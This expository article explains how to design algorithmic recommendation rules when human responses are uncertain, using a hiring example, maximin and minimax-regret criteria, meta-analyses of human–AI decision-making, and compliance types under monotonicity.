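# Choosing recommendation rules when the human response is unknown: worst-case design and learning from limited data

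## Advice, decisions and what the designer does not know

An algorithmic recommendation is advice that software gives to a person, who then makes the decision. Pretrial officers in the United States read a computed risk score before they set bail, doctors consult decision-support systems, and hiring managers receive the results of automated assessments. The designer of such a system has to choose a recommendation rule, a function that turns the algorithm's information about a case into advice. Designers usually train a model to predict outcomes and recommend the action that looks best given its predictions. This would be the right method if people followed every recommendation, but they don't, and the designer seldom knows in advance when they will.

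Worst-case design is one way to choose a recommendation rule without knowing how people will respond to it. The designer lists plausible response models, each specifying what people would decide under every possible recommendation, and picks the rule with the best worst-case performance across them. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024; revised November 2026) develops a version for yes-or-no decisions.

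### The model and a hiring case

A person chooses between two actions, D = 1 (hire, treat, detain) and D = 0 (do not). Each case has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result that would follow action 1 and Y(0) the result that would follow action 0, both on a scale where more is better. Only one of them happens. X is the algorithm's information about the case and U is the person's. The two may overlap, and neither has to contain the other. The person has U and the recommendation but not X, and may also have different goals from the designer, like a manager who favours applicants she gets on with.

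The rule f converts X into a recommendation R, which takes one of three values: 1 (do it), 0 (do not do it) or ∅ (no recommendation). H is the unassisted decision, which the person makes without an algorithm. The designer wants to maximize the average of Y(D) but controls D only through R.

An imaginary firm hires warehouse supervisors. Every applicant takes a written test, and only the algorithm has the score. The manager interviews the applicants and calls their former employers. The firm gains 1 from hiring a good supervisor, loses 1 from hiring a bad one, and gets 0 from rejecting an applicant. There are 300 applicants, 100 in each of three score bands, and the example assumes it is known from the start who would do well.

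| Test score | Good / bad applicants | Manager alone hires (good / bad) | Result, manager alone | Result, hire all | Result, hire none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 / 90 | 5 / 35 | −30 | −80 | 0 |
| Middle | 60 / 40 | 50 / 5 | +45 | +20 | 0 |
| High | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 | +80 | +80 | 0 |

The automation benchmark is the rule that would be best if every recommendation took effect automatically. It recommends 1 where the average effect of acting, τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], is at least zero, and 0 elsewhere. Here τ is −0.8 for low scores, 0.2 for middle scores and 0.8 for high scores, so the benchmark recommends rejecting candidates with low scores and hiring everyone else. If these recommendations took effect automatically, 240 of the 300 decisions would be right (80%), compared with 235 (78%) for the manager alone.

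The algorithm is much less impressive as advice. Following it on low scorers saves the firm 30, because the manager is too inclined to hire people who interview well. It adds nothing on high scorers, because she hires all of them anyway. In the middle band, her telephone calls had already ruled out 35 of the 40 bad applicants, but the algorithm doesn't use information from those calls and recommends all 100 applicants. If she follows the advice, the firm's result for that band drops from 45 to 20. Over all 300 applicants, the advice raises the firm's result from 95 to 100.

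### The triage rule

A designer who knew where the manager goes wrong could do better with the same predictions. At each x, the triage rule compares the averages of Y(1), Y(0) and Y(H) and recommends 1, 0 or ∅, depending on which is largest. ∅ means no recommendation, which leaves the decision to the person. In the example, the rule recommends rejection for low scores and makes no recommendation for middle ones. For high scores, recommending a hire has the same result as making no recommendation. If the manager follows the advice she gets and otherwise decides as before, the firm earns 125 and 265 decisions (88%) are right.

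The idea goes back to *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019), which applied it to photographs of the retina that doctors grade for diabetic eye disease. Doctors made errors on roughly 5.5% of cases. Having an algorithm grade every photograph cut the error rate to 4%, and having it grade only some of them, leaving the rest to doctors, cut the rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, but far more than its average on a small share of the others. Part of the gain came from doctors spending the time they saved on the remaining photographs, a benefit the hiring example leaves out.

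McLaughlin and Spiess give conditions under which each rule is optimal. The triage rule is optimal if people follow every recommendation and their active decisions, which they make on cases without a recommendation while the algorithm is in use elsewhere, match their unassisted ones. The automation benchmark is optimal if people follow every recommendation and either the designer must always give one or the recommended action is, in every kind of case, on average at least as good as the person's own choice. Outside those conditions, they split the value of a rule into a triage effect, which is what the rule would achieve under the triage assumptions, and a response effect, which covers everything people do differently. The response effect can be positive, as when a manager overrides bad advice, or negative, as when she rejects good advice. She may also learn something from the lack of a recommendation,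 since an applicant without one probably has a middling score.

A person adds value by overriding bad advice. The psychologist Paul Meehl called the relevant cases "broken legs". A formula may predict well that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but not if he broke his leg this morning. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive conditions under which a human-machine pair outperforms both of its members, which depend on whether either can spot and correct the other's errors. In their seven clinical case studies, they also describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm gradually reduces the human corrections that would have made the pair perform even better.

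Improving the algorithm's accuracy can therefore be the wrong goal. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, simulated a user who accepts confident advice and works out the other cases herself, which takes effort. For that user, the algorithm's accuracy matters only on the cases where she accepts its advice. Training a linear model to maximize the team's expected payoff on hospital mortality data lowered the model's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, from 88.1%, and raised the expected payoff from 0.694 to 0.760. But the payoff calculated from actual right and wrong answers fell from 0.800 to 0.765, and the same mismatch appeared on most of their datasets. The argument is sound, but the training method was not yet reliable and was tested only with simulated users.

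In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 job applications on the applicant's mathematical ability, for which he had objective test results. He randomly gave some recruiters an algorithm that was right about 85% of the time and others one that was right about 75% of the time, and told them which they had. The recruiters with the better algorithm judged the applicants less accurately. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to simply follow the recommendation. Experienced recruiters drove the effect. Because the response to advice changed with the quality of the rule that produced it, it is harder for a designer to measure the response once and reuse it for other rules.

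### What the experiments on advice have found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the standard summary of this literature, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person took the final decision after input from an algorithm. The paper reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation. People with an algorithm did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the algorithm working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This second comparison gave g = −0.27 in tasks where participants chose among fixed options, the kind of task a recommendation rule serves. In tasks that involved creating something it gave g = 0.19, an estimate too imprecise to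 distinguish from zero.

When the person alone beat the algorithm alone, the pair beat both, by 0.46. When the algorithm was stronger, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. In one set of experiments in the sample, the algorithm had the same accuracy, 73%, on two tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair 69%, which was worse than the algorithm alone. On classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust advice about it, though their data do not test this. The idea matters to the designer because the same predictive accuracy went with a loss on one task and a gain on the other.

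Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. The same team has since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results as of October 2026, which cover 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Pairs again beat people alone, by 0.53, and fall short of the better partner, by 0.35. The shortfall estimate rests on only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

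The main challenge to the pessimistic reading comes from Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical study gave participants about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the human–AI pair outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.12, while in the others it underperformed by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study randomized feedback, so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, people quite plausibly learn when to trust an algorithm if they are told how their decisions turned out. In that case, the designer will face a different response after a year than in the first month.

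Without that learning, the difficulty seems to be telling good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) compared ordinary advice with a procedure in which a person and an algorithm judge independently and a second person settles disagreements. The procedure did better on all ten datasets, and the analysis attributed the difference to people's weak ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. It requires a second person's time whenever the first two judgments differ.

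Evidence from courts suggests that algorithmic recommendations have small effects on judges' decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw a risk assessment and its recommendation at about 1,900 bail hearings. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% to 75% but did not make the decisions more accurate. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the wider literature on judges and also finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

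The results behind all these averages vary widely. In the 2024 meta-analysis, nearly 98% of the variance in the comparison with the better partner came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. A designer with a new task and a new group of users therefore cannot rely on these averages to know how those users will respond.

### Data limited in kind and data limited in number

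Designers usually do have a file of past decisions. The supervisor firm's file would hold each applicant's test score, whether the manager hired the applicant, and how those she hired turned out. Such a file can fall short in two ways, which need different remedies.

However large the firm's file is, it cannot show how the manager responds to advice, because she made every decision in it without any. Suppose the firm considers recommending a hire for everyone in the middle band, where she used to reject 45 applicants, 10 of them good, and suppose the recommendation can only turn rejections into hires. If she changes her mind about only the 10 good ones, the band yields 55. If she changes her mind about only the 35 bad ones, it yields 10. Making no recommendation yields 45, provided she decides as before. Nothing in the file favours one of these responses over another, and a file of a million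 applicants would still leave a range of 10 to 55. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data of the available kind would narrow the quantity only to a range.

McLaughlin and Spiess list three further gaps. First, active decisions may differ from the unassisted ones on file. Second, active decisions and compliance, the adoption of a recommendation whichever way it points, may change when the designer changes the rule, much as Dell'Acqua's recruiters behaved differently with a better algorithm. Third, the file has outcomes only for the action the manager took, so the firm never learns how the applicants she rejected would have performed. This third gap is known as the selective labels problem. Much of the theory sets it aside by assuming that the designer knows both potential outcomes for past cases, which is more realistic in a laboratory than in a personnel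 department. Different data, such as data from a trial that randomises the advice, can narrow some of these gaps. Without such data, the designer has to fill them with assumptions.

A file can also have too few cases to give reliable estimates of even the quantities it measures. In the middle band 60% of applicants are good, so the automation benchmark should recommend hiring. In a random sample of ten such applicants, the bad ones outnumber the good about one time in six, and a designer who trusted that sample would recommend rejecting them. With a hundred applicants this happens less than 2% of the time. The triage rule needs more cases than the automation benchmark does, because it also depends on how often the manager is wrong within each band, separately for the people she hires and the people she turns away. She would reject only four or five of ten middle-band applicants, and the designer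 would have to estimate her error rate on rejections from those.

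## Worst-case loss, worst-case gain and worst-case regret

For its middle-band applicants, the supervisor firm has to choose between recommending a hire, which could earn anywhere from 10 to 55, and making no recommendation, which earns 45. A decision criterion reduces each option's possible results to one number and ranks the options by that number. The criteria now used for recommendation rules come from the statistics of the 1940s and 1950s, and they can lead to different answers about whether an algorithm should give any advice.

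### Wald's worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald outlined the oldest of these criteria in 1939 and developed the theory in full in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). One of his examples is an inspector deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of factory goods. She does not know what share of the batch is defective and can test only some of the items. A decision function specifies what she will do after each possible set of test results. Its risk is her expected loss from using it, including the cost of testing, and depends on the true share of defective items. A minimax solution is a decision function that minimizes the largest risk across all the states of the world she considers possible.

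Wald compared this to a game in which Nature chooses the state, the experimenter chooses the decision function, and neither sees the other's choice. He admitted that Nature can hardly want the experimenter to lose, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, since the experimenter does not know Nature's choice. He recommended minimax solutions for problems where nobody knows how probable each state is.

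For a designer of recommendations, the unknown state is the response model. Let V(f, m) be the average outcome when the designer uses rule f and people respond according to model m. Wald's criterion looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. Since a loss is just an outcome with its sign reversed, this is the same as looking for the rule with the largest worst-case outcome:

max over f of [ min over m of V(f, m) ], where m ranges over the plausible set.

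This is the maximin criterion, which McLaughlin and Spiess use to state their design problem. They called it "minimax" in the 2024 versions of their paper, but the problem is the same.

The designer can also work with gains over unassisted decisions, by subtracting the average unassisted outcome from every V(f, m). A firm with a large file knows that average, because the file shows how the manager's own decisions turned out. Subtracting the same number everywhere doesn't change the ranking of rules, so minimax loss, maximin outcome and maximin gain all pick the same rule. If people who get no recommendation decide as they did before, a rule that never recommends anything has zero gain, so the maximin rule's worst-case gain is never negative.

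The three versions can differ when the designer does not know the unassisted result. Suppose the firm opens a branch in a new town. The manager alone would earn 100 if the applicants are strong and 0 if they are weak. With the algorithm she would earn 80 or 10. The algorithm has the better worst-case outcome, 10 rather than 0. But its worst-case gain is −20, if the applicants are strong, while leaving her alone gives a gain of 0 in both cases.

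### Savage and regret

A rule can have a bad worst case simply because every rule does badly in that state. Leonard Savage thought a decision-maker should measure each result against the best one available in the same state. The shortfall is the regret of the rule:

R(f, m) = [ max over g of V(g, m) ] − V(f, m).

The minimax regret rule has the smallest worst-case regret over the plausible set. Regret is the same whether the designer computes it from outcomes or from gains over the unassisted result, because that result cancels out.

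Savage (1954), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, called this quantity "loss". He disliked the word "regret" because it was "charged with emotion" and because it suggested that people would always find out what they had missed. He also gave Wald much of the credit. In the problems Wald considered typical, the best available result is zero in every state, so regret equals Wald's loss.

Savage's argument against Wald's version uses the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1. Using it costs 10 if it is defective and brings a benefit of 1 if it is sound. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome buys a new ladder, which may be sensible. Now suppose a free test gives the right answer 95% of the time. Following the test has an expected result of −1.45 if the ladder is defective, which is worse than −1, so this person throws the ladder away whatever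 the test shows. The same would happen with any test that sometimes passes a defective ladder. Judged by regret, the test is well worth using, because following it has a regret of at most 0.45, while throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2.

Economists took up worst-case regret through *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (Manski, 2004), which studies how a planner should use data from a randomised experiment to choose treatments for a population. Manski came to the subject from his work in the 1990s on partial identification, which can leave a planner unsure which of two treatments is better on average. Regret became the usual measure in the research that followed. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) suggests thinking of worst-case regret as the most a policymaker could have to pay to compensate everyone who got the wrong treatment for what they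 lost.

Suppose doctors know the success rate of the current treatment and run a trial of a new one. A maximin planner ignores the trial. Whatever the trial shows, the new treatment might be slightly worse, and any procedure that ever switches would then sometimes choose the worse treatment, so only a procedure that never switches guarantees the current success rate. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, quotes a 1951 article in which Savage called the maximin criterion "ultrapessimistic" for this reason. Manski also describes a result by the econometrician Jörg Stoye in which the minimax regret rule ignores the trial too, when patients differ on a continuous characteristic and the planner assumes nothing about how the treatment's effect varies with it.

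This objection is weaker when the designer has only records of unassisted decisions, because the designer is then not ignoring any evidence about how people respond to advice. It is stronger once the designer can test the advice on real users. There is also a case for maximin when a system is new, because the designer can promise the people already doing the job that the advice will not make their results worse under any response on the list.

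### One table, three answers

In the middle band of the hiring example, both criteria favour making no recommendation. Compared with that, advising a hire gains 10 at best and loses 35 at worst, so its largest regret is 35, while the largest regret from making no recommendation is 10. With two options and two possible responses, the criteria disagree only if the possible gain from advice exceeds the possible loss.

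Suppose an algorithm's good recommendations would add 0.4 to the average outcome if followed, and its bad ones would subtract 0.6. The designer considers two responses plausible. Under the selective response, people follow only the good advice, and the average outcome rises by 0.4. Under the indiscriminate response, they follow all of it, and the average outcome falls by 0.2. Withholding the advice leaves the average outcome unchanged.

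| Option | Gain, selective response | Gain, indiscriminate response | Smallest gain | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Advise with probability 2/3 | 0.267 | −0.133 | −0.133 | 0.133 |

A maximin designer withholds the advice, because 0 is better than −0.2. A minimax-regret designer gives it, because advising leaves her 0.2 short of the best option if people turn out to be indiscriminate, while withholding leaves her 0.4 short if they turn out to be selective.

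The criteria disagree because they treat missed gains differently. Regret counts a missed benefit as equal to a harm of the same size, while maximin gain ignores missed benefits as long as nobody ends up worse off than before. A hospital that is held responsible for patients harmed by bad advice, but not for patients whom good advice would have saved, may find that maximin gain fits its incentives better, though its patients might prefer regret.

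Randomising between the two options gives lower worst-case regret than choosing either for certain. If the designer advises with probability p, her expected regret is 0.4(1 − p) under the selective response and 0.2p under the indiscriminate one. Raising p lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at p = 2/3, where both are 0.133. Randomising does not help a maximin designer here, because any chance of advising creates a chance of loss under the indiscriminate response.

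If the designer tosses one weighted coin for the whole system, she still advises either everyone or no one, and the actual shortfall may still be 0.2 or 0.4. If she draws separately for each case and gives advice in two thirds of them, the shortfall over many cases will be close to 0.133 whichever response is true. Using separate draws assumes that people respond to a recommendation the same way even when other cases come without one.

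A Bayesian designer instead assigns a prior probability to each possible response and picks the option with the highest average gain. If q is her probability for the selective response, advising has an average gain of 0.4q − 0.2(1 − q). She advises if q is above 1/3, since this gain is then positive. She has no reason to randomise, since mixing two options can't give a higher average gain than the better one.

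Wald proved that, under general conditions, a minimax solution is also the best choice for a Bayesian with a particular prior, which he called the least favourable one. In the table, that prior is q = 1/3, where a Bayesian is indifferent between advising and withholding and would therefore accept the 2/3 lottery. A designer who minimises worst-case regret acts as if she held this belief, although it comes only from the payoffs and she has no evidence for it. If the selective response gained 0.8 and the indiscriminate one still lost 0.2, the implied probability would fall to 1/5, even though she had learned nothing new about users.

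### Adding an option

An option's regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose a third option is to make users read a long explanation before they decide. This would waste selective users' time, for a loss of 1, but make indiscriminate users more careful, for a gain of 0.5. The best result under the indiscriminate response is now 0.5 instead of 0, so the largest regret rises from 0.2 to 0.7 for advising and from 0.4 to 0.5 for withholding. For the long explanation it is 1.4. A designer who minimises regret without randomising therefore switches from advising to withholding, even though she doesn't choose the new option. A maximin designer withholds with or without the third option.

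Lotteries don't remove the problem. Without the third option, the best lottery advises with probability 2/3. With it, the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0.467, and one lottery that achieves this withholds advice with probability 14/15 and uses the long explanation with probability 1/15.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. Minimising worst-case regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the choice between two options not depend on whether a third is available. Savage compared the behaviour to a customer who was going to buy chicken, hears that the butcher also has goose, and asks for duck. Removing an option can also change how the others compare. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player who minimises regret finds three of her four actions equally good. When one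 of the three becomes unavailable, she no longer finds the other two equally good, so no single ranking of the actions can describe her choices.

This makes manipulation possible. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a suitable extra option. The extra option must be extremely good in that scenario, so that every existing option has a large regret there and the one that was best has the least. It must also be terrible in another scenario, so that it is not chosen itself. In the table, the long explanation has this effect.

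Savage replied that nobody had claimed the criterion finds the best option. It was a rule of thumb for situations in which people can't say what "best" means. He also offered an interpretation under which it is natural for a new option to change the choice between existing ones. If a committee must choose together and its members hold different beliefs about the state of the world, minimising the largest regret of any member is a form of compromise. A banquet committee that had settled on chicken might compromise on duck once some members learn that goose is available. Manski argues that consistency between menus has no value in itself and that choices should be judged by their effect on welfare. When the minimax regret choice is unique, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some.

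The dependence also has limits. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives axioms for a version of minimax regret, and under one of them, adding an option that is never strictly the best in any state does not change the choice. For example, adding the long explanation would change nothing if it lost 1 with selective users and 0.1 with indiscriminate ones. The objection therefore matters most when a designer compares a short list of candidate products, since whoever draws up the list can influence the result, and less when the menu already contains every possible recommendation rule.

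### The missing probabilities

Neither maximin nor minimax regret depends on how likely each response is. In 1954, Savage imagined being offered an even-money bet that internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Accepting and refusing the bet both have a maximum regret equal to the stake, so the minimax regret choice is to toss a coin to decide, even though hardly anyone at the time would have thought the bet worth taking.

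He gave a less obvious example from estimation, which he credited to Herman Rubin. A statistician estimates an unknown proportion from 100,000 observations and wants a small squared error. The usual estimate is the share in the sample, and the minimax estimate is slightly closer to one half. If the true proportion is exactly one half, the minimax estimate reduces the expected error by about 0.6%. If the true proportion is more than about 0.04 away from one half, the usual estimate is better, and if it is 1, the usual estimate has no error while the minimax estimate still does. The smallest possible error is zero whatever the true proportion, so loss equals regret and the example counts equally against minimizing worst-case loss and minimizing worst-case regret. A person would prefer the minimax estimate only if they put a probability of at least 0.84 on the proportion lying between 0.4 and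 0.6.

Opocher notes a similar complaint about recent work on policy choice, that the worst case that determines a result is often a degenerate situation nobody expects to meet. He suggests, as one remedy, redefining the worst case after the data arrive, using only the states that are still possible.

The Bayesian method avoids all this if the designer has a prior, but Manski replies that she often doesn't. Bayesians have long disagreed about how to choose priors, even for clinical trials, and they have no agreed default for people without an opinion, although the choice of prior affects the decision. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that Savage himself thought Bayesian decision theory valid only in "small worlds", where a person can think through every possibility in advance. Predicting how people will respond to a system that nobody has used yet seems more like a large-world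 problem.

But in simple cases a Bayesian designer doesn't need a full prior. In the table, the choice depends only on whether the probability of the selective response is above 1/3. A designer who can't name an exact probability may still be confident that it is above or below 1/3.

Although Savage was a Bayesian, he described when he would accept the minimax regret choice. He might not trust his own probabilities enough to act on them, but he could be sure that he would never lose more than a known amount by making that choice. He would be content if that amount was small compared with what he might lose with other options, which he expected mainly when cheap observations were available. The choice in the table does not meet this condition. Even the best lottery has a largest regret of 0.133, when the stakes are only 0.2 and 0.4, and data on unassisted decisions can't reduce it. Later,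 in his 1971 preface to the second edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

Some methods fall between the two approaches. A designer might be willing to say only that the probability of the selective response is between 0.2 and 0.6, and apply the worst case to that range. The average gain from advising could be as low as −0.08, so a maximin designer still withholds. The average regret is at most 0.16 for advising and 0.24 for withholding, so a minimax-regret designer still advises. If the range lay entirely above 1/3, both would advise, and so would any Bayesian whose prior fell within it. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) instead proposes giving each candidate probability distribution a weight and multiplying regrets by the weights. If the indiscriminate response has a weight of 1, the designer advises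 if the selective response has a weight above one half.

Without probabilities or weights, the choice of rule depends heavily on which responses are on the list. The designer ignores any response that is not listed and counts every listed one in full, however improbable. Suppose she adds a perverse response, in which people follow only the bad advice and the result is a loss of 0.6. The largest regret from advising is then 0.6, compared with 0.4 from withholding advice, so a minimax-regret designer who does not randomise stops giving advice. A Bayesian who moved 1% of her probability to the perverse response would lower her estimate of the gain from advising by at most 0.01. If the indiscriminate response were instead removed, leaving only the selective one, even a maximin designer would advise.

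## Which human responses count as plausible

The selective, indiscriminate and perverse responses are only three of the ways a manager might react to advice on 300 applicants, and no designer could list them all. McLaughlin and Spiess instead define the plausible set by conditions. A response model belongs to the set if it agrees with the data and meets every condition. Each new condition removes some responses, so the worst case improves or stays the same. However, the guarantee holds only for users who meet the conditions, and some people do not.

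### Eight patterns of response

For a given applicant, the algorithm can recommend rejection, make no recommendation, or recommend hiring. D(0), D(∅) and D(1) denote the manager's decisions in these three situations. Each is either 1 (hire) or 0 (reject), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns, which fall into four types.

| Type | D(0) | D(∅) | D(1) | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
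| Ignore | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rejects him whatever the algorithm recommends |
| Ignore | 1 | 1 | 1 | Hires him whatever the algorithm recommends |
| Comply | 0 | 0 | 1 | Would reject him, but hires on a "hire" |
| Comply | 0 | 1 | 1 | Would hire him, but rejects on a "reject" |
| Defy | 1 | 0 | 0 | Would reject him, but hires on a "reject" |
| Defy | 1 | 1 | 0 | Would hire him, but rejects on a "hire" |
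| Change | 1 | 0 | 1 | Would reject him, but hires on any recommendation |
| Change | 0 | 1 | 0 | Would hire him, but rejects on any recommendation |

A pattern describes how the decision-maker reacts to the advice on one applicant, so it can differ between applicants. She may ignore the advice on someone whose former employer she has just phoned and follow it on the next applicant.

The types are adapted from a 1996 article by Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin on instrumental variables. An instrument pushes people towards an action without affecting the outcome in any other way, like a lottery for places on a training course. Some people would find a way to take the course even if they lost, some would never take it, and some would take it only if they won. A recommendation pushes a decision in a similar way.

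The comparison requires an assumption called exclusion, which means that the outcome depends on the decision and not on the recommendation that preceded it. If Y(d, r) is the outcome after recommendation r and decision d, then Y(d, r) = Y(d) for every r. A supervisor whom the manager hires on the algorithm's advice must perform exactly as he would have if she had hired him on her own judgement. This assumption can fail, since a manager who has hired someone against advice may watch him more closely, and a doctor may give the recommended treatment but start it later. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, make the same assumption for trials of decision-support tools and call it full mediation. A designer who doubts it can describe the decision in more detail, for instance by separating "hire" from "hire with extra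 supervision", but going from two possible decisions to three raises the number of patterns from eight to 27.

### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is the assumption that D(0) ≤ D(∅) ≤ D(1). A recommendation to hire can turn a rejection into a hire but never a hire into a rejection, and a recommendation to reject can only do the reverse. The assumption rules out the defy and change types and leaves four patterns.

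Two yes-or-no facts are enough to tell these four apart. One is the active decision, A = D(∅). The other is compliance, C, which is 1 if she adopts the recommendation whichever way it points and 0 if she ignores it. Her final decision is then

D = R if there is a recommendation and C = 1; D = A otherwise.

A recommendation therefore makes a difference only if she complies and would otherwise have done the opposite. The average outcome under a rule is

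E[Y(D)] = E[Y(A)] + E[(Y(1) − Y(0)) · 1{R = 1, A = 0, C = 1}] − E[(Y(1) − Y(0)) · 1{R = 0, A = 1, C = 1}],

where 1{…} equals 1 for cases that fit the description in the braces and 0 for all others. The formula starts with the value of her active decisions, adds the effect of hiring those applicants whom a "hire" moves from rejection to a job, and subtracts the effect of hiring those whom a "reject" moves the other way. If the manager's active decisions match her unassisted ones, a "hire" in the middle band affects only the 45 applicants she would have rejected, so the share of good applicants that matters is 10 in 45 and not the 60 in 100 behind the automation benchmark.

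McLaughlin and Spiess defend monotonicity as common sense. A manager will ignore a recommendation she thinks is wrong, given what she knows, and follow one she thinks is right. Some hiring managers require a positive algorithmic result and then apply their own judgement, which is also consistent with monotonicity.

A sensible person could still violate the condition if the rule were strange enough. If an algorithm recommended hiring bad applicants, a manager who noticed would do the opposite. If it made recommendations only about bad applicants, any recommendation would be a reason to reject the applicant. So the condition restricts the rules a designer may consider as well as the people who use them. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) has a similar condition for advice given as a confidence level. If the algorithm's confidence and the person's own confidence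 both rise and nothing else changes, a rational person does not become less willing to act.

Someone who distrusts algorithms usually meets the condition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, describes algorithm aversion as refraining from using a system, for example because people feel able to decide without it or consider its advice inferior. A manager who does this ignores the advice, so C = 0 and nothing is lost. She would defy the advice if she hired someone because the algorithm recommended against him, when she would otherwise have rejected him. In the low band she rejects 60 applicants on her own, 55 of them bad. If she defied the advice by hiring all 60 and kept her other hires, the band's result would fall from −30 to −80. Experiments that record only whether the final decision matched the advice can't distinguish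 ignoring from defying, because that also requires knowing what the person would have decided without the advice.

### The same advice from a different rule

The decision D(1) is the manager's response to a "hire" recommendation from one particular rule, and she may respond differently to the same recommendation from another rule. If the firm's algorithm recommended hiring all 300 applicants, 53% of those recommended would be good. The share is 75% under the automation benchmark, which recommends hiring in the middle and high bands, and it would be 90% if the algorithm recommended only high scorers. A sensible manager would need much worse news from a former employer to overrule a "hire" from an algorithm that recommended only high scorers.

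What a missing recommendation implies about an applicant also depends on the rule. An applicant without a recommendation has a 60% chance of being good if the algorithm recommends rejecting low scorers and hiring high scorers, but a 75% chance if it recommends only rejecting low scorers.

McLaughlin and Spiess therefore attach the rule f to each response and write D_f(r). They read f broadly, to include the explanation, the interface and the user's experience with the system. Experiments support the broad reading. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, ran a preregistered experiment with 752 people who had private information relevant to whether to accept the AI's recommendations. Showing them the AI's reasoning, whether brief or long, made them agree with the AI more and use their own information less. In *The Good,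 the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, learning how good the AI was made people switch to its guess less often if its quality was low or medium, but had little effect if it was high.

Responses also change over time. Wang and Baiocchi separate the immediate effect of a tool, on someone who gets its advice for the first time, from a habituation effect, the further change in someone who has had advice on every earlier case. With habituation, a doctor may learn when the tool is right, stop checking it, or grow tired of its alerts. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials, of which only 51 dealt with such changes.

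The simplest assumption is invariance across rules, meaning that a person reacts to a given recommendation in the same way whichever rule produced it. Engineers often assume this without saying so. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), which is aimed at applications such as driver assistance, models the response as a fixed probability of each action given the recommendation and the situation. McLaughlin and Spiess need invariance only when they learn from rules that have already been tried on users, which a later section covers. When they have data only on unassisted decisions, they let the response vary from rule to rule as long as it stays within the same three limits, one on active decisions and two on compliance.

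### Are active decisions at least as good as before?

The limit on active decisions is that, among cases where the person gets no recommendation or does not comply, her active decisions turn out on average at least as well as her unassisted ones would have:

E[Y(A) − Y(H) | C = 0 or R = ∅] ≥ 0.

Here H is the unassisted decision. Without this condition, monotonicity would be of little use to the designer, because it only compares a manager's reactions under one rule, and introducing the algorithm could still make all her decisions worse. Other designers often assume more. For example, *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) assumes that people who get no advice keep their own initial judgement.

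There are reasons to expect an improvement, such as the time people save on other cases. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested what happens in practice by asking 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes, each with its own treatment. Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw the AI's predictions about all three causes. For the other group, the system hid every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician.

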